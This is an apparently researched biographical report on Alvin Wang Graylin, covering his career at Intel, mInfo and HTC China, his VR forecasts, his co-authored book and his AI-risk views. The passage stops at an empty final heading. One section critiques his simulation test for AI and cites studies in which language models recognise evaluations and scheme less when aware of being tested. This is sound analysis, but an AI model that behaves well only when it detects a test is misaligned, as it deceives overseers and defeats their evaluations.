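# Alvin Wang Graylin: from technology entrepreneur and HTC China president to AI commentator

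## Who is Alvin Wang Graylin, and what did they do before joining HTC?

Alvin Wang Graylin (born in China in 1971) is an American technology executive who ran the Chinese business of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company, and now writes and speaks about artificial intelligence (AI) and relations between the United States and China. He is a digital fellow at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab and a senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Alvin W. Graylin*. Lawfare's *Alvin Wang Graylin* also lists a professorship of AI and technology policy at the University of Washington. He mainly argues that the two countries should cooperate on AI instead of racing to build it. His credibility on this subject comes partly from working in both countries' technology industries for more than three decades. Most details of that work come from Graylin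 himself, through interviews, press releases and short conference and university biographies, and these accounts do not always agree.

A few terms come up throughout this report. Virtual reality (VR) is a computer-generated scene, usually seen through a headset, that responds to the wearer's movements. Extended reality (XR) includes VR as well as augmented and mixed reality, which combine computer images with the wearer's real surroundings. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person in most fields. Export controls here are US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

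### Education and early jobs

Graylin's family moved from China to the United States in 1980, according to the news service of the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department (UW ECE, 2024). He earned an electrical engineering degree from the university in 1993. His interests there were VR for education and the design of parallel processors for neural networks (programs that learn from examples), according to *UW ECE alumnus Alvin Graylin envisions our next reality* (Gillam, 2024).

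As an undergraduate he also worked in the university's Human Interface Technology Lab under Tom Furness, a VR pioneer. He still considers Furness a mentor and later succeeded him as chairman of the Virtual World Society, a nonprofit. On ACM ByteCast (2025), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, Graylin recalled that the equipment cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and put two and a half kilograms on the wearer's head, but could already track the wearer's body around a room at low resolution. He told himself then that everybody would be using VR within ten years. Thirty years later he was still waiting for it to become mainstream.

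His first work in the chip industry was at IBM. He said on ByteCast that he took an internship there, on what became the PowerPC processor, instead of working on a bomber at Boeing, where staff had warned him that he would sit in a windowless room and could never talk about the job. Gillam calls Intel his first full-time employer, which is consistent with the IBM job being an internship. However, his current Stanford profile lists IBM among the companies where he held "senior roles", and AWE's *Alvin Graylin*, a current speaker page for an XR conference, counts it among his executive jobs. Neither gives a title or a date for a senior post at IBM, and the internship is better supported.

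Intel sent him to China in 1994 to help found its office there. By his own account, he was 23, running a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars and managing people who were all older and better educated. He put this down to luck, since he spoke Chinese, came from headquarters and wanted to go. His job was to create a market for home computers. PCs in China then were office machines that cost $2,000 to $3,000, while a typical income, as he remembers it, was $200 or $300 a year. Intel's team worked on cheaper machines, cheaper sales channels and Chinese-language software.

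Accounts of the consumer business's growth differ. On ByteCast, it started from zero, but an older biography on iTV-Asia's *Alvin Graylin* page says it grew from $50 million to $300 million over three years. There is good reason to prefer the older account, which is more specific and a little less flattering. A second biography on the same page says he helped design what became Intel's Itanium processor, though the dates leave only about a year for that work before his time in Shanghai.

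In the late 1990s he ran Asia-Pacific marketing for Intel Online Services, the company's web-hosting arm, and in 2000 he completed two master's degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one in electrical engineering and computer science and one at the Sloan School of Management. MIT's catalogue lists a single thesis submitted for two S.M. degrees, though several biographies call the Sloan degree an MBA. The thesis, *Geographically distributed facilities in the creation of global e-business hosting services* (Graylin, 2000), was on a subject close to his Intel job. One of its two advisers was Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who went on to direct the Stanford lab where Graylin is now a fellow.

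Two jobs in computer security followed. At the antivirus company Trend Micro, in 2001 and 2002, he ran the global business and consumer divisions from Taipei, with yearly revenues of $200 million and $100 million. He then ran the security products business of WatchGuard Technologies in Seattle, with revenues of $80 million. (A 2021 conference biography, on iLRN, rounds this up, placing WatchGuard among companies where he had charge of more than $100 million.)

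The two American startups are the least documented part of Graylin's career before HTC. One did personalised online marketing and the other made financial tools for consumers. The biographies don't give their names or dates, and they differ on his role. iTV-Asia calls him "founder and CEO" of both, while an interview of about 2014 in The Asian Entrepreneur introduces him only as their CEO. On ByteCast he mentioned a startup in Boston after MIT that tried to sell to big web portals and online shops, presumably the marketing company. He finished his thesis in 2000 and started at Trend Micro in 2001, so he cannot have spent long there.

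### mInfo

His best-known company from these years is mInfo, which he started in Shanghai in early 2005. *Alvin Graylin*, a page on the financial-data site Zonebourse, lists Derek Huang as a co-founder. The idea came from a mismatch in the Chinese market. In a press release, mInfo (2007) counted 450 million mobile subscribers in China but only about 120 million internet users. Phones could reach stripped-down web pages through a system called WAP, but only 30 to 40 million people actively used it. More than 90% used text messages.

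mInfo built a search engine that worked by text message. Someone looking for a restaurant, for example, typed a question in ordinary words and sent it to mInfo's number. The software broke the message into words, identified what the person wanted and where, and matched the request to one of about thirty categories, such as restaurants, cash machines, flight times, share prices, weather or ring tones. It then looked up the entry and texted it back. (mInfo described the language technology in its releases only as patent-pending, so the order of the middle steps is partly inference.) The service sent an answer instead of a page of links because, Graylin reasoned at the time, thousands of links were no use on a two-inch screen and most of these users had never opened a web browser. According to the company, people typically had their answer after one or two messages.

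Breaking the message into words is harder in Chinese than in English because written Chinese has no spaces between words, and the same string of characters can often be divided in several ways. A well-known example is 南京市长江大桥, which means "Nanjing City Yangtze River Bridge" if divided after the third character, but "Nanjing mayor Jiang Daqiao", a person who does not exist, if divided after the second and fourth. Readers see immediately which is meant, but a program needs a dictionary and a way to judge which division makes sense in context, and in 2005 it had to do this with little computing power. mInfo also accepted questions in English and in pinyin, the spelling of Chinese in Roman letters, which is ambiguous because many different characters share one spelling. Graylin credits his study of language processing at Washington and of symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules and facts,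 at MIT.

On ByteCast, Graylin compared mInfo's service with today's chatbots: "like what GPT search is today, we were doing back in 2005." The comparison is reasonable for the interface, since in both cases a person asks in everyday language and gets a direct answer, but the underlying technologies have little in common. A generative system uses a large language model, trained on an enormous body of text, to compose a new reply word by word, often after reading web pages it has just fetched. It can attempt a question on nearly any subject and follow up on what came before. mInfo's service, as its releases describe it, picked out the right item from a fixed set of listings and feeds. It could tell a user where to eat in Shanghai but could not have explained the city's history unless someone had built a category for it. The comparison shows that Graylin saw early what people would want from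 search on a phone, but not that mInfo's service led to the technology he now writes about.

People used mInfo mostly for casual searches. The top searches of 2006 were "weather", the singer Jay Chou, "pretty girl", "dining" and "joke". mInfo claimed more than six million registered users at the end of that year, and said in its next annual release that the number had more than doubled (mInfo, 2008). Neither release includes the number of users who came back. The service was free to users, and mInfo planned to fund it through advertising.

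mInfo's business depended on the state-owned phone companies. It sold them its search system and installed it in their data centres, often with its own staff on site. One of the iTV-Asia biographies lists mInfo as the exclusive partner for a China Telecom search service and for mobile search and advertising on a China Mobile social network. mInfo and Medio Systems, an American mobile search company, said in a joint announcement that subscribers of every Chinese operator could reach the service.

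In early 2007, Knowledge at Wharton, the business journal of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, found that the carriers both competed with the search firms and supervised them, an awkward position for a small company. The founder of a rival, Cgogo, complained that neither China Mobile nor China Unicom promoted his brand, although he supplied technology to both. An analyst expected search companies to keep less than a fifth of the money in the market. China Mobile was also raising charges for visits to independent WAP sites. mInfo was better protected than most because it could fall back on text messages. In 2008, it reported that firms relying on WAP alone were dropping out.

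mInfo became the official mobile search provider to the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Graylin says that a team spent six months on the bid, offering a search service that would work in several languages and on any phone, and that the organisers did not believe at first that mInfo could do it. The role brought the company prestige, and he remains proud of it. Other firms were paying tens of millions to use the Olympic logo, and mInfo, in his words, "didn't really get any money for it". This account is Graylin's own, and his biographies repeat the title without adding detail.

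He has also called mInfo "the first mobile search engine in China", which is wrong as stated. In June 2007 mInfo bought a text-message directory for foreigners called Guanxi SMS. mInfo's announcement, *Leading Chinese Mobile Search Provider Acquires Leading English Mobile Search Services* (2007), states that Guanxi had been running since early 2002 and answered queries in English and Chinese in 20 cities. Baidu, China's largest search engine, had opened a WAP search page in November 2004, a few months before mInfo existed. Baidu's page is also evidence against Graylin's recollection that there was no mobile internet at the time.

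The narrower claim that mInfo was first with natural-language mobile search may well be true. In 2007 the company described itself as the only one in China to take natural-language questions by text, WAP and instant message. Bruno Bensaid, who ran the Shanghai chapter of the industry group MobileMonday, singled out the same feature for praise and rated mInfo a strong competitor to the mobile versions of Google and Baidu. He was from outside the company, but mInfo chose to publish his comment in a release about its awards (mInfo, 2007). mInfo used "leading" and "only" in its releases from those years, but "first" comes from an interview nearly twenty years later.

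### Guanxi, MODEL+ and Firefly

mInfo reused the Guanxi name, which is the Chinese word for relationships, for a quite different product. After a conference in Sweden on location services, Graylin had the idea of a phone app that would introduce people to others nearby who suited their personal or professional needs. A small team inside mInfo built the prototype. Private investors put in the first money, and in late 2012 Guanxi became a separate company with funding from Singapore Telecom and the American venture capital firm DFJ. Graylin told The Asian Entrepreneur that early users had mixed reactions and that a version inside WeChat, the dominant Chinese messaging app, was doing better. Asked what he would change, he said that he would have picked a narrower group of users.

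Graylin also co-founded MODEL+ in 2013, which let clients search for and book professional models across different agencies. Another of his ventures, Firefly, was a social app for people attending events. It came out in May 2014 and used some AI and augmented reality. *Alvin Graylin*, a biography from the Shanghai startup programme Chinaccelerator, mentions another social platform that he planned to launch in the first half of 2015, but does not name it.

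His later biographies say that he founded four venture-backed startups, but it is unclear which four. mInfo, Guanxi, MODEL+ and Firefly already make four, and the two American companies bring the total to six. Counting only those with venture capital could bring it back to four, since the Chinaccelerator biography mentions "two other venture-backed" startups before mInfo, and DFJ backed Guanxi. But that list does not match the AWE page, which gives the four fields as conversational search, mobile social, mobile augmented reality and big-data analytics. The first three look like mInfo, Guanxi and Firefly, but the fourth fits none of the named companies well. The page also omits online marketing and consumer finance, although it says that the four startups spanned the US and China. In 2021 the iLRN biography described the four as covering social, advertising technology, search, big data and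 digital media. He clearly started several companies, but his biographies seem to have kept the number four while changing which companies they count.

It is even harder to establish how the four startups ended. ByteCast's host introduced Graylin as having "successfully exited" from all four, which normally means selling them or taking them public. In that interview, Graylin himself said only that he had recently sold "my company" when the chance to run HTC's VR business came up in 2015. He did not name the company, the buyer or the price, and his biographies do not include these details either. mInfo is the most likely candidate because it was the oldest and largest of the four, but Zonebourse still lists him as its chief executive, probably because nobody has updated the entry. There is no account of a sale or closure for Guanxi, MODEL+ or Firefly, only launch dates and, for Guanxi, the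 names of investors.

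## What did Graylin do at HTC and in China's VR industry alliance?

Graylin got the HTC job through a friend who was special assistant to Jack Ma, the chairman of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. By his account on ACM ByteCast, Graylin was helping to start a venture capital firm in Taiwan when Ma spoke to Cher Wang, HTC's chairwoman, who needed someone to run her VR business. The friend was in the room and suggested Graylin. Graylin tried an early prototype of HTC's headset, and Wang asked whether it excited him. He said it did, but that it was not very different from what he had seen as a student twenty years earlier. The story comes only from Graylin, who attributes the appointment to luck.

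### Posts and dates

He tried the prototype in 2015 and joined HTC in 2016, a few months before the Vive headset went on sale. The joining date comes from the journalist Ian Hamilton's notes to Good VR Podcast's *Alvin Wang Graylin On HTC Competing With Meta* (2026). His first job seems to have covered only VR, since a 2016 conference listing on FoodTalks gives his title as "President of VR for China". HTC merged its VR and phone divisions in February 2018, according to a Road to VR headline, and he probably took on its phone business in China around then, although a later biography from China Speakers Bureau dates that role to 2016. He later ran HTC's software business worldwide too, according to VR Days. Its main product was the Vive XR Suite, a set of programs for working, learning and meeting in VR.

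Graylin was president of HTC China from 2016 to 2023, according to his biographies for Metaverse Safety Week and AWE. He still held the post in March 2023, so the handover came later that year. By then he was also global vice president of corporate development, a role he had held since 2022, according to China Speakers Bureau.

Hamilton puts his departure from HTC in 2025. It was probably in the first few months of the year. ByteCast's host introduced him as a current vice president in an episode whose transcript dates from January, and his biography for the Delphi Economic Forum, held from April 9 to 12, puts both HTC posts in the past. (The heading above that biography still lists him as "Global VP: HTC", presumably left over from an earlier version.)

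### Selling the Vive in China

HTC developed the Vive with the games company Valve. Its selling point was "room-scale" VR, which let people move through a virtual scene by walking around a real room. Base stations in the corners of the room swept it with lasers, and sensors on the headset and hand controllers detected the sweeps so that their positions could be tracked. The early headset from Oculus, which Facebook (now Meta) had bought, relied on a camera in front of the wearer. People could lean and turn, but Graylin remembers it as essentially a sit-down experience.

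When Graylin spoke to the podcaster Kent Bye in January 2017 for Voices of VR's *Has China Gone All-In with VR?*, using a Vive to walk around in VR required about $800 for the headset, $1,000 or more for a PC and, by Graylin's estimate, about 25 square metres of space. He thought the space requirement could help sales in China, because a family with that much spare room was clearly successful and would want to show off the headset. He said China was already the Vive's second-largest market and the largest for software on Viveport, HTC's app store. He also cited an HTC survey in which Chinese consumers were willing to pay 20 to 30% more for VR than Americans. He gave no unit sales, so the rankings don't show how large the business was.

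Most American buyers were gamers, while Graylin estimated that businesses, including property companies, hospitals, schools and arcades, made 30 to 40% of purchases in China. A year later he put their share at half in *Alvin Wang Graylin talks with me about Vive Focus, Vive Pro, China* (2018), an interview on the blog of a VR developer and self-described fan.

Arcades let people try VR without buying a headset. Graylin counted about 4,000 of them in China at the start of 2017. Many ran games downloaded from ordinary app stores, sometimes without a proper licence. In response, HTC offered Viveport Arcade, a library of about 300 titles whose developers had agreed to arcade use and received a share of the revenue. Developers had written or adapted 50 to 60 of these specifically for arcades, because customers who pay for five minutes of play don't have time for a tutorial. The service was in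 more than 1,000 arcades, and Graylin expected it to reach 4,000 to 5,000 by the end of the year. Ma (2016), in *China sets up alliance to give real boost to virtual reality sector*, reported that HTC planned to have more than 10,000 "experience sites" in mainland China by the end of 2016, where people could try its headset.

In November 2017 HTC launched the Vive Focus in China. The standalone headset had its own Qualcomm processor and needed no PC, cable or base stations. Qualcomm's *HTC introduces VIVE WAVE VR SDK and VIVE FOCUS* describes its tracking as having six degrees of freedom, meaning it followed both the turning of the head and its movement through space. The hand controller tracked only turning. Graylin said in the 2018 interview that HTC had tried controllers with full tracking, but they needed recalibrating or worked only in certain conditions, so it preferred a simpler one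 that worked well.

HTC launched the Focus in China first as a test, and would sell it elsewhere if the results were good enough. Graylin believed strongly in standalone headsets. He compared PC headsets to Ferraris and standalone ones to sedans, which are good enough for most people and sell in far greater numbers. HTC also offered the underlying software, Vive Wave, to other manufacturers, so that developers could write a program once for many Chinese headsets and sell it through Viveport. Graylin counted more than 200 VR brands in China and did not expect them all to survive.

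### Vive X and the investors' alliance

To give people more to do with its headset, in April 2016 HTC announced Vive X, a $100 million accelerator that gave VR startups money, tools and advice. Graylin told Bye (2021) that he co-headed the programme and was responsible for three of its six locations. These were Beijing, Shenzhen and Tel Aviv, according to his iLRN biography. By 2023 he estimated that HTC had invested in more than 100 companies, "probably 120". According to his Metaverse Safety Week biography, he has funded over 100 startups as "an active investor". That number is so close to HTC's that it probably refers to the company's investments rather than his own.

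The Virtual Reality Venture Capital Alliance (VRVCA) followed in June 2016, with Graylin as president. UploadVR's *HTC Announces VR Venture Capital Alliance with $10 Billion in 'Deployable Capital'* reported 28 investors, including HTC. They would meet every two months in Beijing and San Francisco to hear startups pitch, and each would decide separately whether to invest.

The $10 billion was HTC's tally of all the capital that the members had available for any purpose, not a fund, as bit-tech's *HTC Vive announces VR Venture Capital Alliance* (2016) explained. A firm with $1 billion to invest in any kind of startup would add $1 billion to the total by joining, even if it never backed a VR company. Vive X's $100 million is a better measure of what HTC itself had set aside for VR startups.

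This distinction soon disappeared from Graylin's biographies. A March 2017 Boao Forum for Asia page lists him as president of the "$17B" alliance, and by 2021 the number was $18 billion. The growth could reflect new members, since HTC already counted 37 partner firms by September 2016. None of these biographies includes the amount that members invested in VR.

### The Industry of Virtual Reality Alliance

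The Industry of Virtual Reality Alliance (IVRA), by contrast, had direct ties to the Chinese government. It launched in Beijing on September 29, 2016, with HTC as a founding member. The electronic information division of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided it. HTC's *The Industry of Virtual Reality Alliance Launches In Beijing* (2016) advertised the alliance as the only official, government-endorsed VR organisation in China, and in it Wang promised to help the ministry draw up industry standards. A few months later, Graylin told Voices of VR that HTC was "working directly with the government".

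More than 170 companies and institutions joined the alliance at the start. They included Alibaba, Huawei and several Chinese video companies, as well as Samsung, Nokia, Nvidia, AMD and the French games publisher Ubisoft. HTC listed laboratories and research centres at Stanford, Columbia and the University of Washington among the supporters. By January 2017 Graylin put the membership at over 200, with 30 to 40% from Western markets, and his 2021 biography gives a figure of more than 300.

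Graylin's title was vice-chairman. HTC used it in its launch release and in another release from April 2017, and Graylin used it when he spoke to Bye in 2021. The Boao Forum page from March 2017 and an early National Speakers biography call him chairman instead. In April 2025, the Delphi biography still listed the post as current, though it described his HTC jobs as over.

Ma quoted the ministry's chief engineer, Zhang Feng, on the need for better computing, sensors and ways for people to interact with machines. Diao Shijing, who ran the electronic information bureau, promised a national VR policy by the end of 2016 or in 2017. Diao also wanted a national standard that would specify the weight of headsets and make sure they did not leave people dizzy.

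The alliance released its headset standard, "General Specifications for Virtual Reality Head-Mounted Displays", on April 6, 2017. Eleven members drafted it, including HTC, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. According to HTC's *China Releases First Self-Developed Group Standard for the VR Industry* (2017), the standard set definitions, performance measures and test methods for headsets connected to a computer, standalone headsets and phone holders. It covered display resolution, field of view, position tracking and latency, the delay between a movement and the matching change in the picture. Long delays are one cause of VR sickness, so latency is relevant to Diao's worry about dizziness. HTC's release doesn't give the values a headset had to reach on these measures.

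The standard's drafters received 107 proposals from members and accepted 29 unchanged and another 56 with changes. The result was a group standard, meaning one issued by an industry association, and UploadVR's *HTC's IVRA Introduces VR Headset Standard* described it as guidelines that manufacturers were free to ignore. Graylin made it sound stronger than it was when he called China the first country with an "official VR industry standard". UploadVR also pointed out that the Vive was arguably among the leaders on the measures HTC had helped to choose.

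### Can VR turn a C student into an A student?

Graylin had the highest hopes for VR in schools. He argued that Chinese families, many with only one child, would pay almost anything for a better education. When he asked conference audiences who would spend $1,000 on a powerful games machine, perhaps 5% raised their hands, but everybody did when he asked about a device that would give their child the best teachers in the world. In late 2016 he had a study to cite as evidence that VR worked, and he told Voices of VR that VR-supplemented teaching "can essentially turn a C student into an A student".

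The study was Beijing Bluefocus and Beijing iBokan's *The Impact of VR on Academic Performance* (2016). Graylin spoke of it as research "we" did, but the report lists only these two companies, an e-commerce business and a technology training school. They divided 40 Beijing high-school pupils with physics grades from A to C into four groups of ten, balanced by sex and physics scores. Two groups had a 30-minute lesson on gravitation and spaceflight with a teacher and PowerPoint slides. The other two spent 30 minutes with the same teacher, using the space simulation Universe Sandbox on Vive headsets. One group of each kind took a test immediately afterwards, and the other two took theirs two weeks later.

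| Average score | VR lesson | Ordinary lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight after the lesson | 93 | 73 |
| Test two weeks later (different pupils) | 90 | 68 |
| C-grade pupils, first test | 88 (3 pupils) | 68 (3 pupils) |
| A-grade pupils, first test | 98 (4 pupils) | 76 (4 pupils) |

The famous claim compares the 88, an average of three pupils' scores, with the 76, an average of four. One of the three scored 100, and without that pupil the average falls to 82.5. The report has no significance tests, but it prints every score, so anyone can run them. A standard t-test gives a probability of about 1% that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 93 and 73, and about 30% for the gap between the C pupils and the A pupils. The data therefore give some support to the idea that the VR pupils did better on this test, but very little to the claim that Graylin repeated. The letters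 record how pupils were doing in physics before the lesson, and nobody's school grade changed.

Even the stronger result has problems. HTC's *New Research Suggests VR Offers Exciting New Ways to Unlock Student Potential* (2016) describes a VR "curriculum" that lasted half an hour. VR was also new and exciting for the pupils, and a single lesson cannot show whether the effect would last a school year. HTC said that the VR group's scores fell by "far fewer" points over two weeks. The figures were three points against five and came from separate sets of pupils, so they can't show how much any pupil forgot. In Display Daily's *Can VR Impact Learning?*, the education writer Len Scrogan objected to the commercial authorship and the tiny sample. Scrogan also asked what kind of test the pupils had taken, which matters because multiple-choice questions and essays reward different things.

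Graylin said in January 2017 that HTC was trying to repeat the study on a larger scale and over a longer period, but no replication seems to have appeared. More broadly, *Quantifying the Impact of Immersive VR on Learning Retention* (Burlett and Mobli, 2026) describes earlier findings on VR and learning as mixed and the numerical evidence on retention as limited.

Graylin also addressed parents' worries about children's eyes. HTC had worked with Beijing Children's Hospital on a study of children aged 6 to 13, and he told Voices of VR that in the initial results, about 30% had better eyesight after two hours of VR. He attributed this to the headset making the eyes focus about three metres away, much farther than a book or phone does, but said the researchers were still checking the reason and promised a paper. He gave no matching figure for the comparison group, who drew pictures on iPads,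 and eye-test results can vary from one sitting to the next.

### The forecasts and what happened

When Graylin joined HTC, he expected VR to grow like the iPhone. He recalled on ByteCast that his internal forecast was tens of millions of units and then more than 100 million, probably within five years, or around 2021. In January 2017 he expected hundreds of schools to offer VR science and mathematics courses that year and the government to support wide adoption by 2018. He thought 80 to 90% of the home market would follow once schools had VR. In the 2018 interview he predicted "real momentum" in 2019 and headsets as common as mobile phones in another five to seven years.

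Others were optimistic too. China Daily (2017) cited a Goldman Sachs prediction that VR in education would have 15 million users by 2025. Some of the activity was real. In October 2018 Vivedu, a Beijing company that sold VR classrooms, told China Daily that it had provided classes to many schools and universities and had more than 200 courses. These are the company's own claims, and they describe far less than a headset for every pupil. Graylin has since called education a tough area for businesses because it is heavily regulated and schools are slow to decide.

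He has also conceded that sales fell short. On ByteCast he put the number of VR users in the tens of millions, about a hundredth of the figure for mobile phones. He blamed the early hardware, which had wires and needed a powerful PC, and the awkwardness of wearing a box on one's face. He said the current obstacle was content, because people use a headset heavily for a month or two and then run out of things they want to do with it.

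In 2026 he told Hamilton that Meta's prices were another reason. He said Meta was willing to lose money on every headset, while HTC's headsets cost about twice as much. HTC still matched or beat Meta's sales in some markets, he said, but after about a year it was shipping more to businesses because Meta's consumer price had dropped below HTC's costs. Hamilton concluded that Meta had made it practically impossible for anyone else to help the market grow.

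This explains HTC's retreat from consumers well, but it explains the size of the whole market less well, since cheap headsets ought to bring more people in. The evidence from China also suggests that content held the market back. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought the headset maker Pico and subsidised it in the same way. In Voices of VR's *HTC’s Enterprise VR Strategy + Debate about the Future of AI*, recorded in March 2023, Graylin estimated that Pico had spent perhaps a couple of billion dollars to sell about a million units, and said that too few buyers kept using them. He also said that the biggest thing holding VR back was "not price". Subsidies could still have done long-term harm by driving out smaller manufacturers, which was his main complaint about them.

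HTC increasingly relied on business customers. It aimed the Vive Focus 3, which cost $1,300 in 2021, at businesses in the West and at both businesses and enthusiasts in China. Graylin said that nearly everyone at a private meeting of Chinese VR executives in early 2023 agreed that they would not have survived without business sales.

HTC's share of the Chinese market is unclear. Graylin's biographies list awards instead, and their accounts of those awards differ. According to one, HTC was recognised as China's top VR brand at the World Conference of VR Industry from 2018 to 2022, while according to China Speakers Bureau it won in three years out of four. Worldwide, HTC was shrinking its VR business by the time he left. Google bought part of that business in early 2025, as UploadVR reported in *Meta Reality Labs Revenue Record, Google Acquires Part Of HTC Vive*.

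Graylin still stands by the forecast but has pushed back its date. On ByteCast, he said he expected hundreds of millions of devices within three to five years, as lightweight glasses replaced headsets. He thought generative AI would solve the content problem, because anyone could describe a virtual world in words and have software build it almost for free.

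## How did Graylin come to write and speak about AI and US-China relations?

Graylin had already written a book with Rosenberg about AI and VR when he told ByteCast that generative AI would fill VR's empty worlds. *Our Next Reality* came out as an e-book on March 5, 2024 and in hardback that June, while Graylin was still a vice president at HTC. Its subtitle refers to an "AI-powered metaverse", meaning a network of connected virtual worlds, or what Graylin calls the 3D internet. The last chapters move well beyond the metaverse to superintelligence, economies without work and world politics, the subjects he has mostly spoken about since.

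His co-author, Louis Rosenberg, built an early mixed-reality system for the US Air Force and founded the VR company Immersion in 1993. Rosenberg now runs Unanimous AI, which makes software that combines the judgement of groups of people.

### A book in the form of a debate

The book covers 13 questions, with Graylin usually taking the optimistic side and Rosenberg the sceptical one. In February 2024 they explained the format to Kent Bye for Voices of VR's *"Our Next Reality" Book Debates Future of XR + AI*. Rosenberg said most books on the subject came from either cheerleaders or doomers. Graylin thought warnings alone got people's attention but gave them no hope. They agreed on much, including that AGI and the metaverse were coming and that no single company should control the metaverse.

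They put AI and XR in one book because they think each needs the other. A headset uses AI to follow the wearer's eyes and hands, recognise speech and map the room. Robots and self-driving cars learn about physical space in simulations, and some robots learn from people in headsets who steer them through a task. On ByteCast, Graylin said that the next generation of AI would be impossible without XR. That overstates the dependence, because a simulator can train a robot without anyone wearing a headset, and language models have improved enormously by learning mainly from text, images and code.

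Rosenberg and Graylin disagreed about how AI would affect art. Rosenberg feared that it would flood the culture with imitations of past work and take the commercial jobs, such as logo design, that pay artists' rent. Graylin expected a renaissance, because people who no longer had to work for a living could make whatever they liked. But this assumes society has already found a way to support them. Bye made a similar objection to the whole book, arguing that Graylin takes choices that might suit a future with a universal basic income and applies them to the present, where a few technology companies would collect most of the gains.

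Graylin also drew on his 18 years in China. He expected the country to build a national metaverse with more than a billion users, which others could learn from, and he favoured a universal online ID, arguing that people behave better under their real names. When Bye raised censorship and China's "social credit" system, Graylin replied that Western accounts of social scoring were mostly made up. He said the system was aimed at people who broke the law or failed to repay large loans, and that his friends on the blacklist could still take the train but not fly first class. He was right that China has no single score for every citizen. However, Chinese courts bar blacklisted debtors from flying in any class, and he did not answer the point about censorship.

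One short passage is meant for a future AGI. Graylin told Gillam he hoped such a system would scan it, see itself as humanity's descendant and treat people well, as its ancestors. (Gillam defined AGI as sentient, which many definitions do not require. Graylin told Bye that nobody knows whether future systems will be sentient.) Language models learn from books, so one could take in the passage, but it would be a minute part of the training text. A system can also understand that people hope for respect without having any reason to respect them. Rosenberg thought the family comparison was misleading and suggested imagining the AI as a creature that had just arrived from outer space.

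Bye thought the book strongest on how AI would soon change XR and said it "starts to go off the rails" when it reaches superintelligence. He also thought two sides were too few, since AGI might never arrive. Library Journal's reviewer found the book complicated but thought-provoking, and reported that Graylin and Rosenberg both considered fears of AI overblown and expected a conscious AI to develop compassion. That is Graylin's view, but Rosenberg told Bye that it was wishful thinking and that governments should contain superintelligence as they do nuclear weapons. Bye was probably right that the book leans towards optimism, since a professional reviewer missed this basic disagreement.

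Gillam also mentions favourable reviews from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and from Erik Brynjolfsson, among others. Brynjolfsson had advised Graylin on his MIT thesis, so he was not a neutral reader.

### Graylin's views on AI risk in 2024

Graylin said he was not afraid of a mature superintelligence. He told Gillam that it would "by definition" have enough knowledge and experience to make wise and compassionate decisions. He suggested to Bye that it might one day govern like Plato's philosopher king, or at least advise human leaders, and said he would rather trust an AI than either main candidate in that year's US presidential election.

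The weak point in Graylin's argument is the step from knowledge to compassion. Rosenberg imagined a superintelligence that wants more solar power and strips away the atmosphere because it blocks some of the sunlight. It bears people no ill will but has no reason to keep them alive. Graylin answered that such a system would have fusion power by then, but that still wouldn't give it a reason to keep people alive. His better answer was that the outcome depends on the goal people give the system at the start. An AI built to understand the universe might want to keep humans around as a source of new information. But then its good behaviour would come from its goal, not its intelligence. Graylin also compared a superintelligence's interest in human opinions to his own interest in those of an ant crossing his table, which gives little reason to expect compassion.

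He worried more about early AGI, which could be powerful before it had sound judgement. He compared it to uneducated young people whom a bad leader can easily manipulate. He was also certain that some people would misuse AI, for example to make chemical weapons or viruses, or to carry out cyberattacks. On ByteCast he said that an attacker who finds a security hole first has a large advantage, and that misuse is harder to monitor when a model runs on someone's own device instead of in a data centre.

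His proposal for dealing with early systems came from VR. Developers would put a model into a virtual world with a billion simulated inhabitants and see whether it became aggressive or compassionate. Graylin himself raised the main objection on ByteCast, which is that a clever system might only pretend to be good until it had real power. He replied that the simulation could run for a million or even a billion years of virtual time, apparently assuming that no system could pretend for that long.

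This would work if pretending were difficult and the system occasionally slipped. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving itself away each year would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years undetected, and practically no chance of lasting a million. But a system that could recognise the simulation could behave well throughout the test, however long it lasted, and differently outside it.

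Models can already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found evidence that OpenAI models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were aware of a test than when they were not. Neither team tested anything like Graylin's billion-person world, but their results support the objection.

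The very long runs are also impractical. Even at a million times normal speed, a billion virtual years would take a thousand real ones. An AI that kept learning throughout would no longer be the one its developers wanted to release, and resetting it repeatedly would turn one long test into many short ones. Simulations can still catch bad behaviour that a system does not hide.

### Jobs and forecasts

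Graylin expected AI to displace workers soon, starting with office jobs and moving on to manual and service work as humanoid robots spread. He told Bye that this could affect 10 to 40% of people, or more. He said he had seen it on a small scale at mInfo, whose search system allowed Chinese phone companies to lay off 30% of their call-centre staff. He didn't think losing jobs was necessarily bad, because people with a secure income could turn to research or art, but he warned of "chaos" if governments failed to provide a safety net.

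He thought XR could help people retrain and sell services across borders, including virtual art, music and childcare. It would also give them a sense of purpose, which many now get from their jobs. The economic part of this plan conflicts with his prediction that AI will be able to generate virtual worlds almost for free, because people who make them by hand would then find it hard to charge much.

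His forecasts from this period were:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| February 26, 2024 (interview with Bye) | AGI is fairly likely by the end of the decade |
| February 29, 2024 (Gillam's article) | AI could replace most labour, mental and manual, in about a decade if progress continues at the same rate |
| January 2025 (release of the ByteCast episode) | AGI is very probable within one to five years, with superintelligence probably months or years later |

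Graylin's two AGI forecasts both end around 2030 but differ in how soon AGI could arrive. In 2024 he was less confident than people who expected it within two or three years, but by the time of the podcast he thought it could be as little as one year away. He supported the first forecast by citing Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, which he described as some 2,000 research scientists. His VR predictions had also been much too early, as he admitted to Bye.

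### "There can be no winners"

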